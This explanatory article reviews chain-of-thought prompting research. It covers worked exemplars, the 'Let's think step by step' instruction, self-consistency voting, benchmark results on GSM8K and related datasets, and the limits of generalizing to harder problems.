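# Chain-of-thought prompting: worked examples, the "step by step" instruction, and their limits on harder problems

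## Prompts, worked examples and intermediate steps

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. It comes in two versions, both from 2022. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) put a few solved problems, with their working, in front of the question. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, May 2022) replaced the solved problems with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". Both versions led models to write out steps, and large models got many more arithmetic problems right. It has taken much longer to work out whether this improvement carries over to problems longer or more complicated than the examples.

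### What a prompt does

A language model takes text as input and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this produces sentences, and all the text generated so far is part of the input for the next token. For a given prompt, the output is the same on every run if the software always picks the most likely token, but it can differ if the software draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

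The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was trained to predict the next token in its source text (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*). Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller collection of text, usually chosen for one task.

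A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue, and it does not change the model's parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues classified prompts by how many solved examples, usually called exemplars, they contain. A zero-shot prompt has none and a few-shot prompt has several. Because the parameters do not change, exemplars have no effect on the next call unless the user supplies them again. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe this limitation as forgetfulness.

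Despite the name "few-shot learning", a model may not learn anything from exemplars. Reynolds and McDonell argued that exemplars mostly indicate which of the model's existing skills the user wants, and they tested this on French-to-English translation. On the larger of the two GPT-3 versions they tried, a bare prompt consisting of the two languages' names and colons scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Ten exemplars in the original GPT-3 format scored 27.9, and adding a single exemplar to the bare prompt lowered its score to 27.6. Results from one task and two models prove little in general, but ten sentences are too few to teach anyone French, and the same doubt applies to worked arithmetic. A model that copies its method from the exemplars should fail on problems they don't cover, whereas a model that uses them only as a cue for something it learned in training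 could solve many of those problems.

### One question under four prompts

Wei and colleagues illustrate their technique with two problems. In the exemplar, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so he ends up with 11. The model must then work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Kojima and colleagues add templates for prompts without exemplars, which extends the comparison to four forms of prompt.

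| Form of prompt | Before the cafeteria question | After the cafeteria question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | Nothing | "The answer is" |
| Standard prompting (few-shot) | The tennis-ball question and "The answer is 11" | A blank for the answer |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting | The tennis-ball question, then: 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, 5 + 6 = 11, the answer is 11 | A blank for the answer |
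| Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting | Nothing | "Let's think step by step" |

Under standard prompting, the model in the illustration incorrectly answers 27. With the worked exemplar, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9. The illustration has one exemplar to save space; the main arithmetic experiments used eight, or four for multiple-choice algebra. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that a model produces before its final answer. "Let's think step by step" is a trigger sentence, meant to start the reasoning. After writing its steps, the model receives a second prompt for the final answer in a fixed format.

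Writing "3" first may help the model reach 9 because it spreads the work over more passes through the model. If the result has to come right after "The answer is", the model must do both the subtraction and the addition in a single pass. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Show Your Work* that a model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass provides a fixed amount of computation however difficult the question. When the model writes out the steps, the pass that produces the 3 only has to compute 23 − 20, and the pass that produces the 9 can use the text "3 + 6 =" immediately before it. This account is plausible, but a chain of thought supplies both extra passes and useful content, and an example like this one can't separate their effects.

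The tennis-ball exemplar uses only multiplication and addition, but the cafeteria problem needs subtraction, which the model must have learned in training. Even in the simplest illustration, the exemplar supplies a format and a rough pattern, and the model fills in the rest.

### Where the technique came from

Before 2022, one group of researchers had already been training models to write out solutions, and users of GPT-3 had been prompting it to give intermediate steps.

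In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Wang Ling and three co-authors collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a rationale, a written explanation that leads to the answer. They trained a network from scratch to generate the rationale first and then choose among the five options. It answered 36.4% of the test questions correctly, while standard networks scored near the 20% expected from guessing. Most of the problems it solved needed only one or two operations, such as finding how many cakes make 120 slices at 10 slices a cake, and the team already saw each further step as an added difficulty. Later researchers used the dataset, AQuA, as a benchmark for comparing models.

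Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied the idea to models of the GPT-3 family and released GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics that became central to chain-of-thought research. It has about 8,500 problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, each with a solution in ordinary language. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The steps are 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies per person.

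A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when the team fine-tuned it on full solutions, but 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to output the answer alone. This is the clearest early measurement of how much the steps help. Extrapolating from their results, the team estimated that fine-tuning would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80%. Within about a year, PaLM, a Google model with only 540 billion parameters, came close to that score, reaching 74.4% in the results Kojima and colleagues list. It used chain-of-thought exemplars and self-consistency, which means sampling several chains of thought for one question and taking the most common final answer.

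Nye and colleagues called their intermediate text a scratchpad and wrote it in compact notation. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives a 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives an 8 and carries 0, and finally the result, 86. They trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without the scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while larger models with it did better than smaller ones. The team also tried few-shot prompts with four exemplars that evaluate a polynomial term by term, a method that differs from few-shot chain-of-thought prompting only in name and notation. Accuracy rose from 8.8% to 20.1% in a model of 137 billion parameters. The scratchpad didn't always help. On real Python programs with only 374 training tasks, models that wrote out each intermediate state predicted the output correctly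 5% of the time, compared with 10% for direct prediction.

Work on prompting was less systematic. Zachary Robertson's 2020 post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* records a long exchange in which he led GPT-3 through summing a list, correcting it along the way and using separate copies of the model for separate parts of the task. A commenter noted how much of the work a person does in such demonstrations. Reynolds and McDonell wanted to remove the need for that person, so they proposed general-purpose openings such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". They printed a few outputs but did not measure accuracy on any set of problems. In one output, GPT-3 computed f(f(3)) in steps for f(x) = x·x and got 27, but the correct answer is f(9) = 81.

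Wei and colleagues describe their contribution as a combination of two approaches, fine-tuning on written solutions and few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning requires someone to write thousands of solutions, and ordinary few-shot prompting did poorly on reasoning, so they put a handful of written solutions in the prompt.

More recently, developers have gone back to training. They train a language model further, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that end in a correct answer), so that it writes long chains of thought without being prompted to. The result is called a reasoning model. Such models were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

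### Three ways to be harder than the examples

"Harder than the examples" covers at least three different situations, and a model can cope with one and fail at another.

The simplest way for a problem to be harder than the exemplars is to need only more repetitions of the steps they show. In the last-letter task, which Wei and colleagues introduced as a toy test, the model has to join the last letters of a list of words, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Their exemplars had two words and their harder test items had three or four, such as "Amy Brown Lady Gaga", which gives "ynya". Success on such longer items is called length generalization, and the nine-digit sums in the scratchpad experiment also test it.

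A problem can also combine familiar parts in an arrangement that no exemplar has, and solving it takes compositional generalization. Suppose one exemplar joins the last letters of words and another reverses the order of a list. A question that asks for both, applied to "Amy Brown", has the answer "ny", and it is no longer than the exemplars. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses a very small version of this problem, built from strings of letters and two rules: move each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then move the first letter of the string to the end. Under these rules, APPL becomes NCCY and then CCYN. A model trained on APPL may then be given PALP, which has the same letters in a new order, or APPY, which includes a new letter.

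Longer problems usually have a new structure as well, so the effects of length and structure are easy to confuse. For example, an eight-step GSM8K problem given after two-step exemplars is longer than the exemplars and also combines steps in a new way. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) separates the two using Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It defines length generalization as success on puzzles larger than any in training, and compositional generalization as success on puzzles of the same size that use patterns of operations held back from training.

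Other problems need a procedure that the exemplars never show, often a search. The solution to the tennis-ball problem goes directly from the given numbers to the answer. To find which two of 4, 9, 15 and 21 add up to 24, however, the solver has to try pairs and discard those that fail until it reaches 9 and 15, and the tennis-ball example doesn't demonstrate this process. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, similarly divides problems into exploratory (known skills on more complex instances), compositional (several learned strategies together) and transformative (a different way of thinking about the problem).

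Success in any of these situations is called easy-to-hard generalization. Huang and Chang (2022) warn in their survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that chain-of-thought prompting can struggle with tasks that need compositional generalization. As a remedy, they describe decomposition, which means splitting the problem into subproblems and solving them in order, with each solution drawing on the earlier ones.

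All of these definitions depend on what counts as "the examples". We can see the exemplars in a model's prompt, but we mostly can't see its training text. Kojima and colleagues list the lack of public information about training data among the limitations of their work. A search problem may be unlike any in the prompt but common in the training text. A good score on a "harder" problem, unlike a bad one, could therefore come from training on similar problems.

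### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to judge how well chain-of-thought prompting works and where it fails. Benchmark comparisons test a model on the same questions with and without intermediate steps. They show how large the gain is and on which tasks, but little about its cause. To investigate the cause, researchers alter the prompt, for instance by putting mistakes into the worked examples, and see which features the gain depends on. Other tests keep the procedure fixed while the problem grows, and can locate the size at which accuracy breaks down. Error analyses examine the chains of thought line by line, and can distinguish a slip in arithmetic from a misread question.

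Proofs establish what a given type of network can or cannot compute with a given number of intermediate steps. They hold for any model that meets their assumptions, but a proof that a network could carry out a procedure doesn't mean that training will produce one that does. In controlled training, researchers train a model, usually a small one, on data they generated. They know exactly what is in the data, so they can be confident that a test problem is new to the model, but a much larger model might behave differently.

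## The first benchmark results with worked examples

Wei and colleagues compared standard prompting with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting on the same test questions, using the same exemplar problems. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from the steps written in the exemplars, or from what those steps lead the model to write.

The team wrote eight exemplars by hand, without trying different versions, and used them on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. The exemplars are easy, and none needs more than two steps. In one, a server room has nine computers and gains five more on each of four days, so 5 × 4 = 20 and 9 + 20 = 29. In another, a parking lot has three cars and two more arrive. For the fifth benchmark, the multiple-choice algebra of AQuA, the team used four problems and solutions from its training set.

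The other four benchmarks are collections of word problems, and GSM8K is the hardest. In one of its problems, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise the house's value by 150%. The solver has to find his profit, which is $70,000. SVAMP and ASDiv contain problems as simple as subtracting a $25 discount from the price of a $76 pack of DVDs. MAWPS has four parts, ranging from single-operation problems to problems with several operations.

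The models came from five families: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, the smaller UL2, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. All of them used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every position. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example "I am sleepy. I start a pot of". The model gives "coffee" a probability of 0.661, "water" 0.119 and "tea" 0.057, so greedy decoding always continues with "coffee". Each question therefore gets only one chain of thought, even if the most likely next word starts a wrong line of reasoning.

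### Arithmetic

The table gives the percentage of problems the largest model in each family solved, first with standard prompting and then with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

| Benchmark | UL2 20B | LaMDA 137B | GPT-3 175B | Codex | PaLM 540B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 4.1 → 4.4 | 6.5 → 14.3 | 15.6 → 46.9 | 19.7 → 63.1 | 17.9 → 56.9 |
| SVAMP | 10.1 → 12.5 | 29.5 → 37.5 | 65.7 → 68.9 | 69.9 → 76.4 | 69.4 → 79.0 |
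| ASDiv | 16.0 → 16.9 | 40.1 → 46.6 | 70.3 → 71.3 | 74.0 → 80.4 | 72.1 → 73.9 |
| AQuA | 20.5 → 23.6 | 25.5 → 20.6 | 24.8 → 35.8 | 29.5 → 45.3 | 25.2 → 35.8 |
| MAWPS | 16.6 → 19.1 | 43.2 → 57.9 | 72.7 → 87.1 | 78.7 → 92.6 | 79.2 → 93.3 |

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting roughly tripled the accuracy of GPT-3, Codex and PaLM. With eight short exemplars, PaLM reached 56.9%, just above the previous record of 55%, which Cobbe's team had set by fine-tuning GPT-3 on 7,500 solutions and training a second model, a verifier, to choose among its outputs. The gains on SVAMP and ASDiv were much smaller. LaMDA scored five points lower on AQuA with chains of thought than without them, but both scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing, and the difference could be chance because the test has only 254 questions.

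The four parts of MAWPS show most clearly where the steps help. A typical problem in SingleOp, the easiest part, is to add 7 bottle caps to 7 others. PaLM 540B solved 94.1% of these problems with either prompt, and GPT-3 did slightly worse with chains of thought (88.8%) than without (90.9%). In a typical MultiArith problem, a cafeteria orders 42 red and 7 green apples, 9 students want fruit, and the solver must find how many apples are left over. Chains of thought raised PaLM's score on MultiArith from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3's from 33.8% to 91.7%.

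Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves 94% of the problems can gain at most six points. But under standard prompting, PaLM almost never failed at a single operation and still solved fewer than half of the MultiArith problems, even though the apple problem, for example, needs only two operations of the same kind. When it wrote out the steps, it did as well on several operations as on one. We would expect this if the difficulty lies in doing all the operations in a single pass through the model.

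Wei and colleagues also used a short Python program to correct the models' arithmetic. It recalculated each equation in a chain of thought and carried the result into later equations. PaLM's GSM8K score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so most of its remaining failures had some other cause.

### Commonsense questions

The results were more mixed on five tests of everyday knowledge, with PaLM 540B improving clearly on four. On Sports Understanding, where the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, its accuracy rose from 80.5% to 95.4%. Accuracy also rose from 49.0% to 65.3% on working out dates, from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water), and from 80.8% to 91.7% on planning a household robot's actions. On CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, it rose only from 78.1% to 79.9%.

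Chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-3's accuracy on CSQA from 79.5% to 73.5% and Codex's from 82.3% to 77.9%. It did not improve GPT-3's accuracy on StrategyQA.

The exemplars suggest a reason. For a sentence in which Joao Moutinho catches a pass in the NFC championship, the chain states that Moutinho plays soccer and that the NFC championship is part of American football, so the sentence is implausible. The conclusion depends on both facts. In a CSQA exemplar about soaking up extra ink, the chain states only that the answer must be something that can absorb ink, and that of the options only a blotter is used for that. This restates the question and gives the answer without breaking the problem into smaller parts. Wei and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with their arithmetic results, where one-step problems also gained little.

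### Model size

The gains depended heavily on the size of the model. These are the GSM8K scores, again with standard prompting first:

| Family | 7 to 8 billion parameters | 62 to 68 billion | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaMDA | 3.2 → 1.6 | 5.7 → 8.2 | 6.5 → 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 4.0 → 2.4 | (no model) | 15.6 → 46.9 |
| PaLM | 4.9 → 4.1 | 9.6 → 29.9 | 17.9 → 56.9 |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought, some of which repeated themselves or never arrived at an answer. Answering directly avoids these failures, which helps explain why most models below 10 billion parameters scored lower with chains of thought. Weak arithmetic also lowered scores. When the Python program checked its arithmetic, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 rose from 12.5% to 28.3% on SVAMP, so it had set up many problems correctly and then miscalculated.

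Wei and colleagues estimated that the technique starts to help at about 100 billion parameters, but their data support only a rough estimate. It already tripled PaLM's accuracy at 62 billion parameters but helped LaMDA little at 68 billion, and the GPT-3 family had no model between 6.7 and 175 billion.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, classified chain-of-thought prompting as an emergent ability, meaning one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They also discussed the objection that benchmarks can make gradual progress look sudden because they give credit only for the final answer. For example, if a problem takes four steps and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 6% of such problems. At 70% per step it solves 24%,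 and at 90% it solves 66%. The team accepted that scoring could hide gradual improvement, but considered this an incomplete explanation, because they saw similar jumps on tasks where the model only has to pick a category.

They also warned that such thresholds are not fixed and that better training data might lower them. The threshold of 100 billion parameters applied to the models of 2022, but models of 7 to 8 billion parameters now reason in steps. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring one of these smaller models to 91% on GSM8K.

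### Different writers, orders and numbers of exemplars

A gain that depended on one lucky set of exemplars would be of little use. Wei and colleagues had reason to worry about this, because in an earlier experiment, just reordering the exemplars had raised GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment classification test from 54.3% to 93.4%.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested several sets of worked examples on LaMDA 137B. Two other members of the team wrote their own chains of thought for the same eight problems, and the first writer produced a terser version. Three more prompts used random problems from GSM8K's training set, with solutions by crowd workers who knew nothing of the project. On GSM8K, standard prompting scored 6.5%, while these prompts scored from 11.1% for the terse version to 17.6% for one written by the other team members. The best prompt improved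 on standard prompting by more than twice as much as the worst.

The order of the exemplars hardly mattered for arithmetic. Across five random orders, the GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The gains also generally remained when the team varied the number of exemplars, and doubling the number in the standard prompt from 8 to 16 didn't raise its score to that of chain-of-thought prompting.

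Accuracy on the coin-flip task varied unusually widely with who wrote the chains of thought and with the order of the exemplars. In this task, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. Guessing scores about 50%. LaMDA scored 99.6% with the first writer's chains of thought, 77.5% with the second's and 71.4% with the third's. When the third writer's exemplars were reordered, accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points. Wei and colleagues suspect that several exemplars in a row with the same answer push the model towards that answer.

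The other exception came up in preliminary experiments on reversing a list of five items. Two co-authors tried but could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

Both exceptions are artificial tasks, which may be significant. A model's training text probably contains many worked sums, so almost any sensible worked example could be enough to make the model use the method. The text probably contains far fewer written procedures for tracking a coin or reversing a list, so the worked example has to supply the procedure itself. If that is right, careful wording matters most for the least familiar tasks. However, two exceptions are not enough to establish this, and the team tested these variations on only one model.

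### Voting among several chains of thought

Greedy decoding produces one chain of thought, and a wrong step can lead to a wrong answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) kept the same exemplars and changed only the decoding. They sampled multiple chains and took a vote among them, a method called self-consistency.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" includes a problem about Henry, who makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip. The first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end, and the problem asks how far he rode between them. With greedy decoding, PaLM 540B calculated 60 − 20 = 40, which left out the second stop. One sampled chain calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at 60 − 15 = 45 miles and then subtracted 20, which also gives 25. If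 a third sample repeated the greedy mistake, the answers would be 25, 25 and 40, and a majority vote would select 25. The vote counts only the final answers, so the two correct chains support the same answer even though their reasoning differs.

The chains differ because the software draws each token at random. A setting called the temperature, t, controls how random the draw is. The model assigns every possible token j a score lⱼ, and the software draws that token with probability proportional to exp(lⱼ/t). At t = 1 these are the model's own probabilities, and as t approaches 0 the draw approaches greedy decoding. For PaLM, Wang and colleagues used t = 0.7 and drew only from the 40 most likely tokens at each position. In the earlier example, "coffee" is 5.6 times as likely as "water" at t = 1 and about 12 times as likely at t = 0.7, so the chains vary but seldom contain very unlikely words.

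With m chains and final answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns

argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if chain i ends in answer a and 0 if it doesn't. In other words, it returns the answer with the most votes.

With 40 chains per question, PaLM 540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, from 79.0% to 86.6% on SVAMP and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA. Codex rose from 60.1% to 78.0% on GSM8K. Smaller models gained less. UL2, for instance, rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

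Voting can work even when most of the chains are wrong. If 40% of a model's chains end in the right answer and no single wrong answer accounts for more than 20%, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right one. The method assumes that correct chains agree with one another while mistakes lead to many different answers. It fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, and sampling more chains then makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

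Two comparisons help show where the gain comes from. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability PaLM assigned to its chain, adjusted for length, and the GSM8K score was 74.1%, no better than with a plain count. PaLM assigned about the same probability to correct and incorrect chains, so the weights did little to separate them. The team also took a vote among 40 greedy answers from LaMDA, each from a prompt with the exemplars in a different order. This scored 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 17.1% for a single greedy chain and 27.7% for a vote among 40 sampled chains, so varying the reasoning helped far more than varying the prompt.

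Self-consistency also recovered some of the accuracy that chain-of-thought prompting can lose. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% with standard prompting, 79.1% with one chain of thought and 86.3% with a vote among several chains. The comparison is somewhat unfair to standard prompting, which had only one attempt.

Generating forty chains takes about forty times as much computation as generating one. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy usually levelled off quickly and suggested starting with 5 or 10 chains. The method is now less useful for strong models on these kinds of problems, because they already make few errors. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested a version in which a second model picks the most consistent answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one chain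 to 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times as much computation.

The failure described above is common when weak models answer hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports tests of small models from two families on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark of 198 questions. Majority voting did harm on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that answers with more votes were more often right, and they suggested using agreement as a measure of confidence, but agreement did not predict correctness on the science questions. Voting is therefore most useful on moderately difficult problems, where the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

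### What fixed benchmarks leave open

GSM8K was already a partial test of easy-to-hard generalization, although Wei and colleagues did not present it as one. Its problems take two to eight steps and the exemplars take at most two, so many of the problems PaLM solved were probably longer than anything in its prompt. But we can't tell from the overall score of 56.9% how accuracy changed from two steps to eight. Nor can we tell by comparing GSM8K with SingleOp, because GSM8K problems not only have more steps but also have harder wording and involve percentages and units. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to lengthen a problem while keeping everything else the same. Wei and colleagues did this only in their two toy tasks, joining letters and flipping coins.

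Another difficulty is that a model may have seen the test questions, or similar ones, during training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K. People who tried both sets under time pressure solved about the same number of problems from each. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, and the models with the largest drops tended to give GSM8K's own text a high probability, which suggests partial memorization. The strongest models' scores hardly dropped, and even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

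*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a drop on the new problems doesn't prove memorization, since the two sets may differ in some unmeasured way, or a model may have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorizing its answers. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI deliberately added GSM8K's training problems, but not its test problems, to GPT-4's training data. The report advises readers to treat the model's score as something between true few-shot performance and the result of training for the benchmark.

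Overlap between GSM8K and the training data is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the comparison between prompts. If PaLM had simply memorized answers, it should have produced them under standard prompting too, but it solved only 17.9% of the problems that way. Memorized worked solutions are harder to rule out, because a model that had seen many of them could benefit especially from a prompt that asks for similar text.

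The comparison also doesn't show why the steps help. The benefit could come from the extra passes through the model, the content of the steps, the output's resemblance to worked solutions in the training text, or some combination of these. Wei and colleagues therefore also tested versions of the prompt that kept some of these features and removed others.

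## Benchmark results with a single instruction

Kojima and colleagues gave their models no worked examples and used the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", for arithmetic, calendar dates, coin flips and common sense. On most tasks with several steps, accuracy was far higher than with the question alone, which suggests that models don't depend on worked examples to copy a method from.

### Two prompts for one answer

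In one test problem, Megan receives 11 pieces of Halloween candy from neighbors and 5 from her older sister, and eats 8 a day. The model has to work out how long the candy lasts. When the prompt was just the question and "The answer (arabic numerals) is", the model answered 3 days, which is wrong. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting uses two calls to the model instead:

1. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step." The model writes that Megan has 16 pieces in total and would divide them over two days, with 8 pieces for each.
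2. The second prompt consists of the first prompt, the chain of thought that the model has just written, and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model continues with 2.

A short program then takes the first number in this continuation as the answer.

The method needs the second call because the chain of thought has no fixed form. The first number in Megan's chain is 11, and nothing in the text marks the result for a program to find. Few-shot prompting avoids this problem because every exemplar ends with "The answer is" and a number, so the model copies that ending and the program searches for those words. Kojima and colleagues also adapted the closing words to the type of answer, for example "among A through E, the answer is" for multiple choice, so their method still includes a little wording for each task.

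The model sometimes does part of the reasoning in the second call. With a different trigger sentence, the chain for Megan's problem stopped after the total of 16, before the division, apparently because it reached the 128-token limit. The model still gave the correct answer in the second call.

### Twelve datasets

Kojima and colleagues used 12 datasets and 17 models, with greedy decoding throughout. They tested only text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, on all the datasets. The table gives its accuracy in percent, first for a direct answer and then with "Let's think step by step". The team ran most comparisons twice because the wording used to request the final answer can affect the score.

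| Dataset | Closing words adapted to the task | Plain "The answer is" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith | 17.7 → 78.7 | 22.7 → 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 → 40.7 | 12.5 → 40.5 |
| AQuA | 22.4 → 33.5 | 22.4 → 31.9 |
| SVAMP | 58.8 → 62.1 | 58.7 → 63.7 |
| SingleEq | 74.6 → 78.0 | 78.7 → 78.7 |
| AddSub | 72.2 → 69.6 | 77.0 → 74.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (CSQA) | 68.8 → 64.6 | 72.6 → 64.0 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 → 54.8 | 54.3 → 52.3 |
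| Working out dates | 49.3 → 67.5 | 33.6 → 61.8 |
| Tracking three swapped objects | 31.3 → 52.4 | 29.7 → 52.9 |
| Last letters of four words | 0.2 → 57.6 | (one version only) |
| Four coin flips | 12.8 → 91.4 | 53.8 → 87.8 |

As with worked examples, the large gains are on tasks that take several steps. The instruction made almost no difference on SingleEq and AddSub, which contain easier problems that need little intermediate work.

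The 42-point gain on StrategyQA is an artifact of the low baseline. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions should score about 50%, so a score of 12.7% suggests that the model mostly failed to give a usable yes or no. With the plain wording, it scored 54.3% without the "step by step" instruction and slightly less with it. The coin-flip baseline of 12.8% has the same problem, but the instruction still improves the coin-flip score with the plain wording.

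On the last-letter task, the model went from almost no correct answers to more than half. In one of its remaining mistakes, it correctly listed the last letters of "Lamont Frederick Lance Esperanza" as t, k, e and a, but then joined them as "tkaea".

CommonsenseQA scores fell under both wordings, but these scores are only a rough guide to the quality of the reasoning. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model wrote that it would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and answered "house". The official answer is "child's room". The scoring program also accepted a faulty answer. Asked what someone needs for getting in shape, the model gave three of the five options, and the program counted this as correct because the first letter listed was the right one. Kojima's team read 50 of the answers marked correct and found a faulty chain of thought behind 22% of them, often because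 the model had not given a single answer.

### One sentence compared with eight exemplars

The team also gave text-davinci-002 the eight arithmetic exemplars that Wei and colleagues had written.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| 8 standard exemplars | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| 2 chain-of-thought exemplars | 84.8 | 41.3 |
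| 8 chain-of-thought exemplars | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| 8 chain-of-thought exemplars, each starting with the sentence | 92.8 | 51.5 |

The instruction did more than twice as well as eight solved problems that showed no working, and on GSM8K it did about as well as two problems with working shown. The instruction alone therefore gives most of the benefit of chain-of-thought exemplars on these benchmarks. Exemplars still do substantially better on MultiArith, where the error rate was 21% with the instruction and 7% with eight exemplars. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the general-purpose instruction often improves results less than a prompt written for the task.

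PaLM 540B showed the same pattern. The "step by step" instruction raised its GSM8K score from 12.5% to 43.0%, compared with 56.9% for worked examples. Adding self-consistency with 40 chains narrowed the gap between the two prompts from 14 points to 4 (70.1% and 74.4%). On SVAMP, however, the instruction alone left PaLM's score unchanged at 63.1%, while worked examples raised it to 79.0%.

Adding the "step by step" instruction led PaLM to solve 35.3% of all GSM8K problems that it had missed when answering directly, but also to miss 4.8% that it had solved. In one problem it newly missed, Marissa has walked 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour for the whole trail. She has one hour left, so she must walk at 6 miles per hour, which was PaLM's direct answer. In its chain of thought, PaLM used the target average as her speed for the remaining distance, calculated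 that it would take 1.5 hours, and arrived back at 4 miles per hour. Some of the other losses were not reasoning errors, because the instruction occasionally made PaLM produce only line breaks.

### Sixteen trigger sentences

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 openings on the 600 MultiArith problems to see how much the wording matters. They classed nine as instructive, four as misleading and three as irrelevant.

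| Opening | Type | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let's think step by step. | instructive | 78.7 |
| First, | instructive | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | instructive | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | instructive | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | instructive | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | instructive | 70.3 |
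| Let's think | instructive | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | instructive | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | instructive | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
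| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1 |

The irrelevant sentences did no better than the 17.7% from answering directly, so merely adding a sentence before the answer doesn't help. Reynolds and McDonell had proposed the fourth opening in 2021 but hadn't measured its effect, and it would have given them most of the gain.

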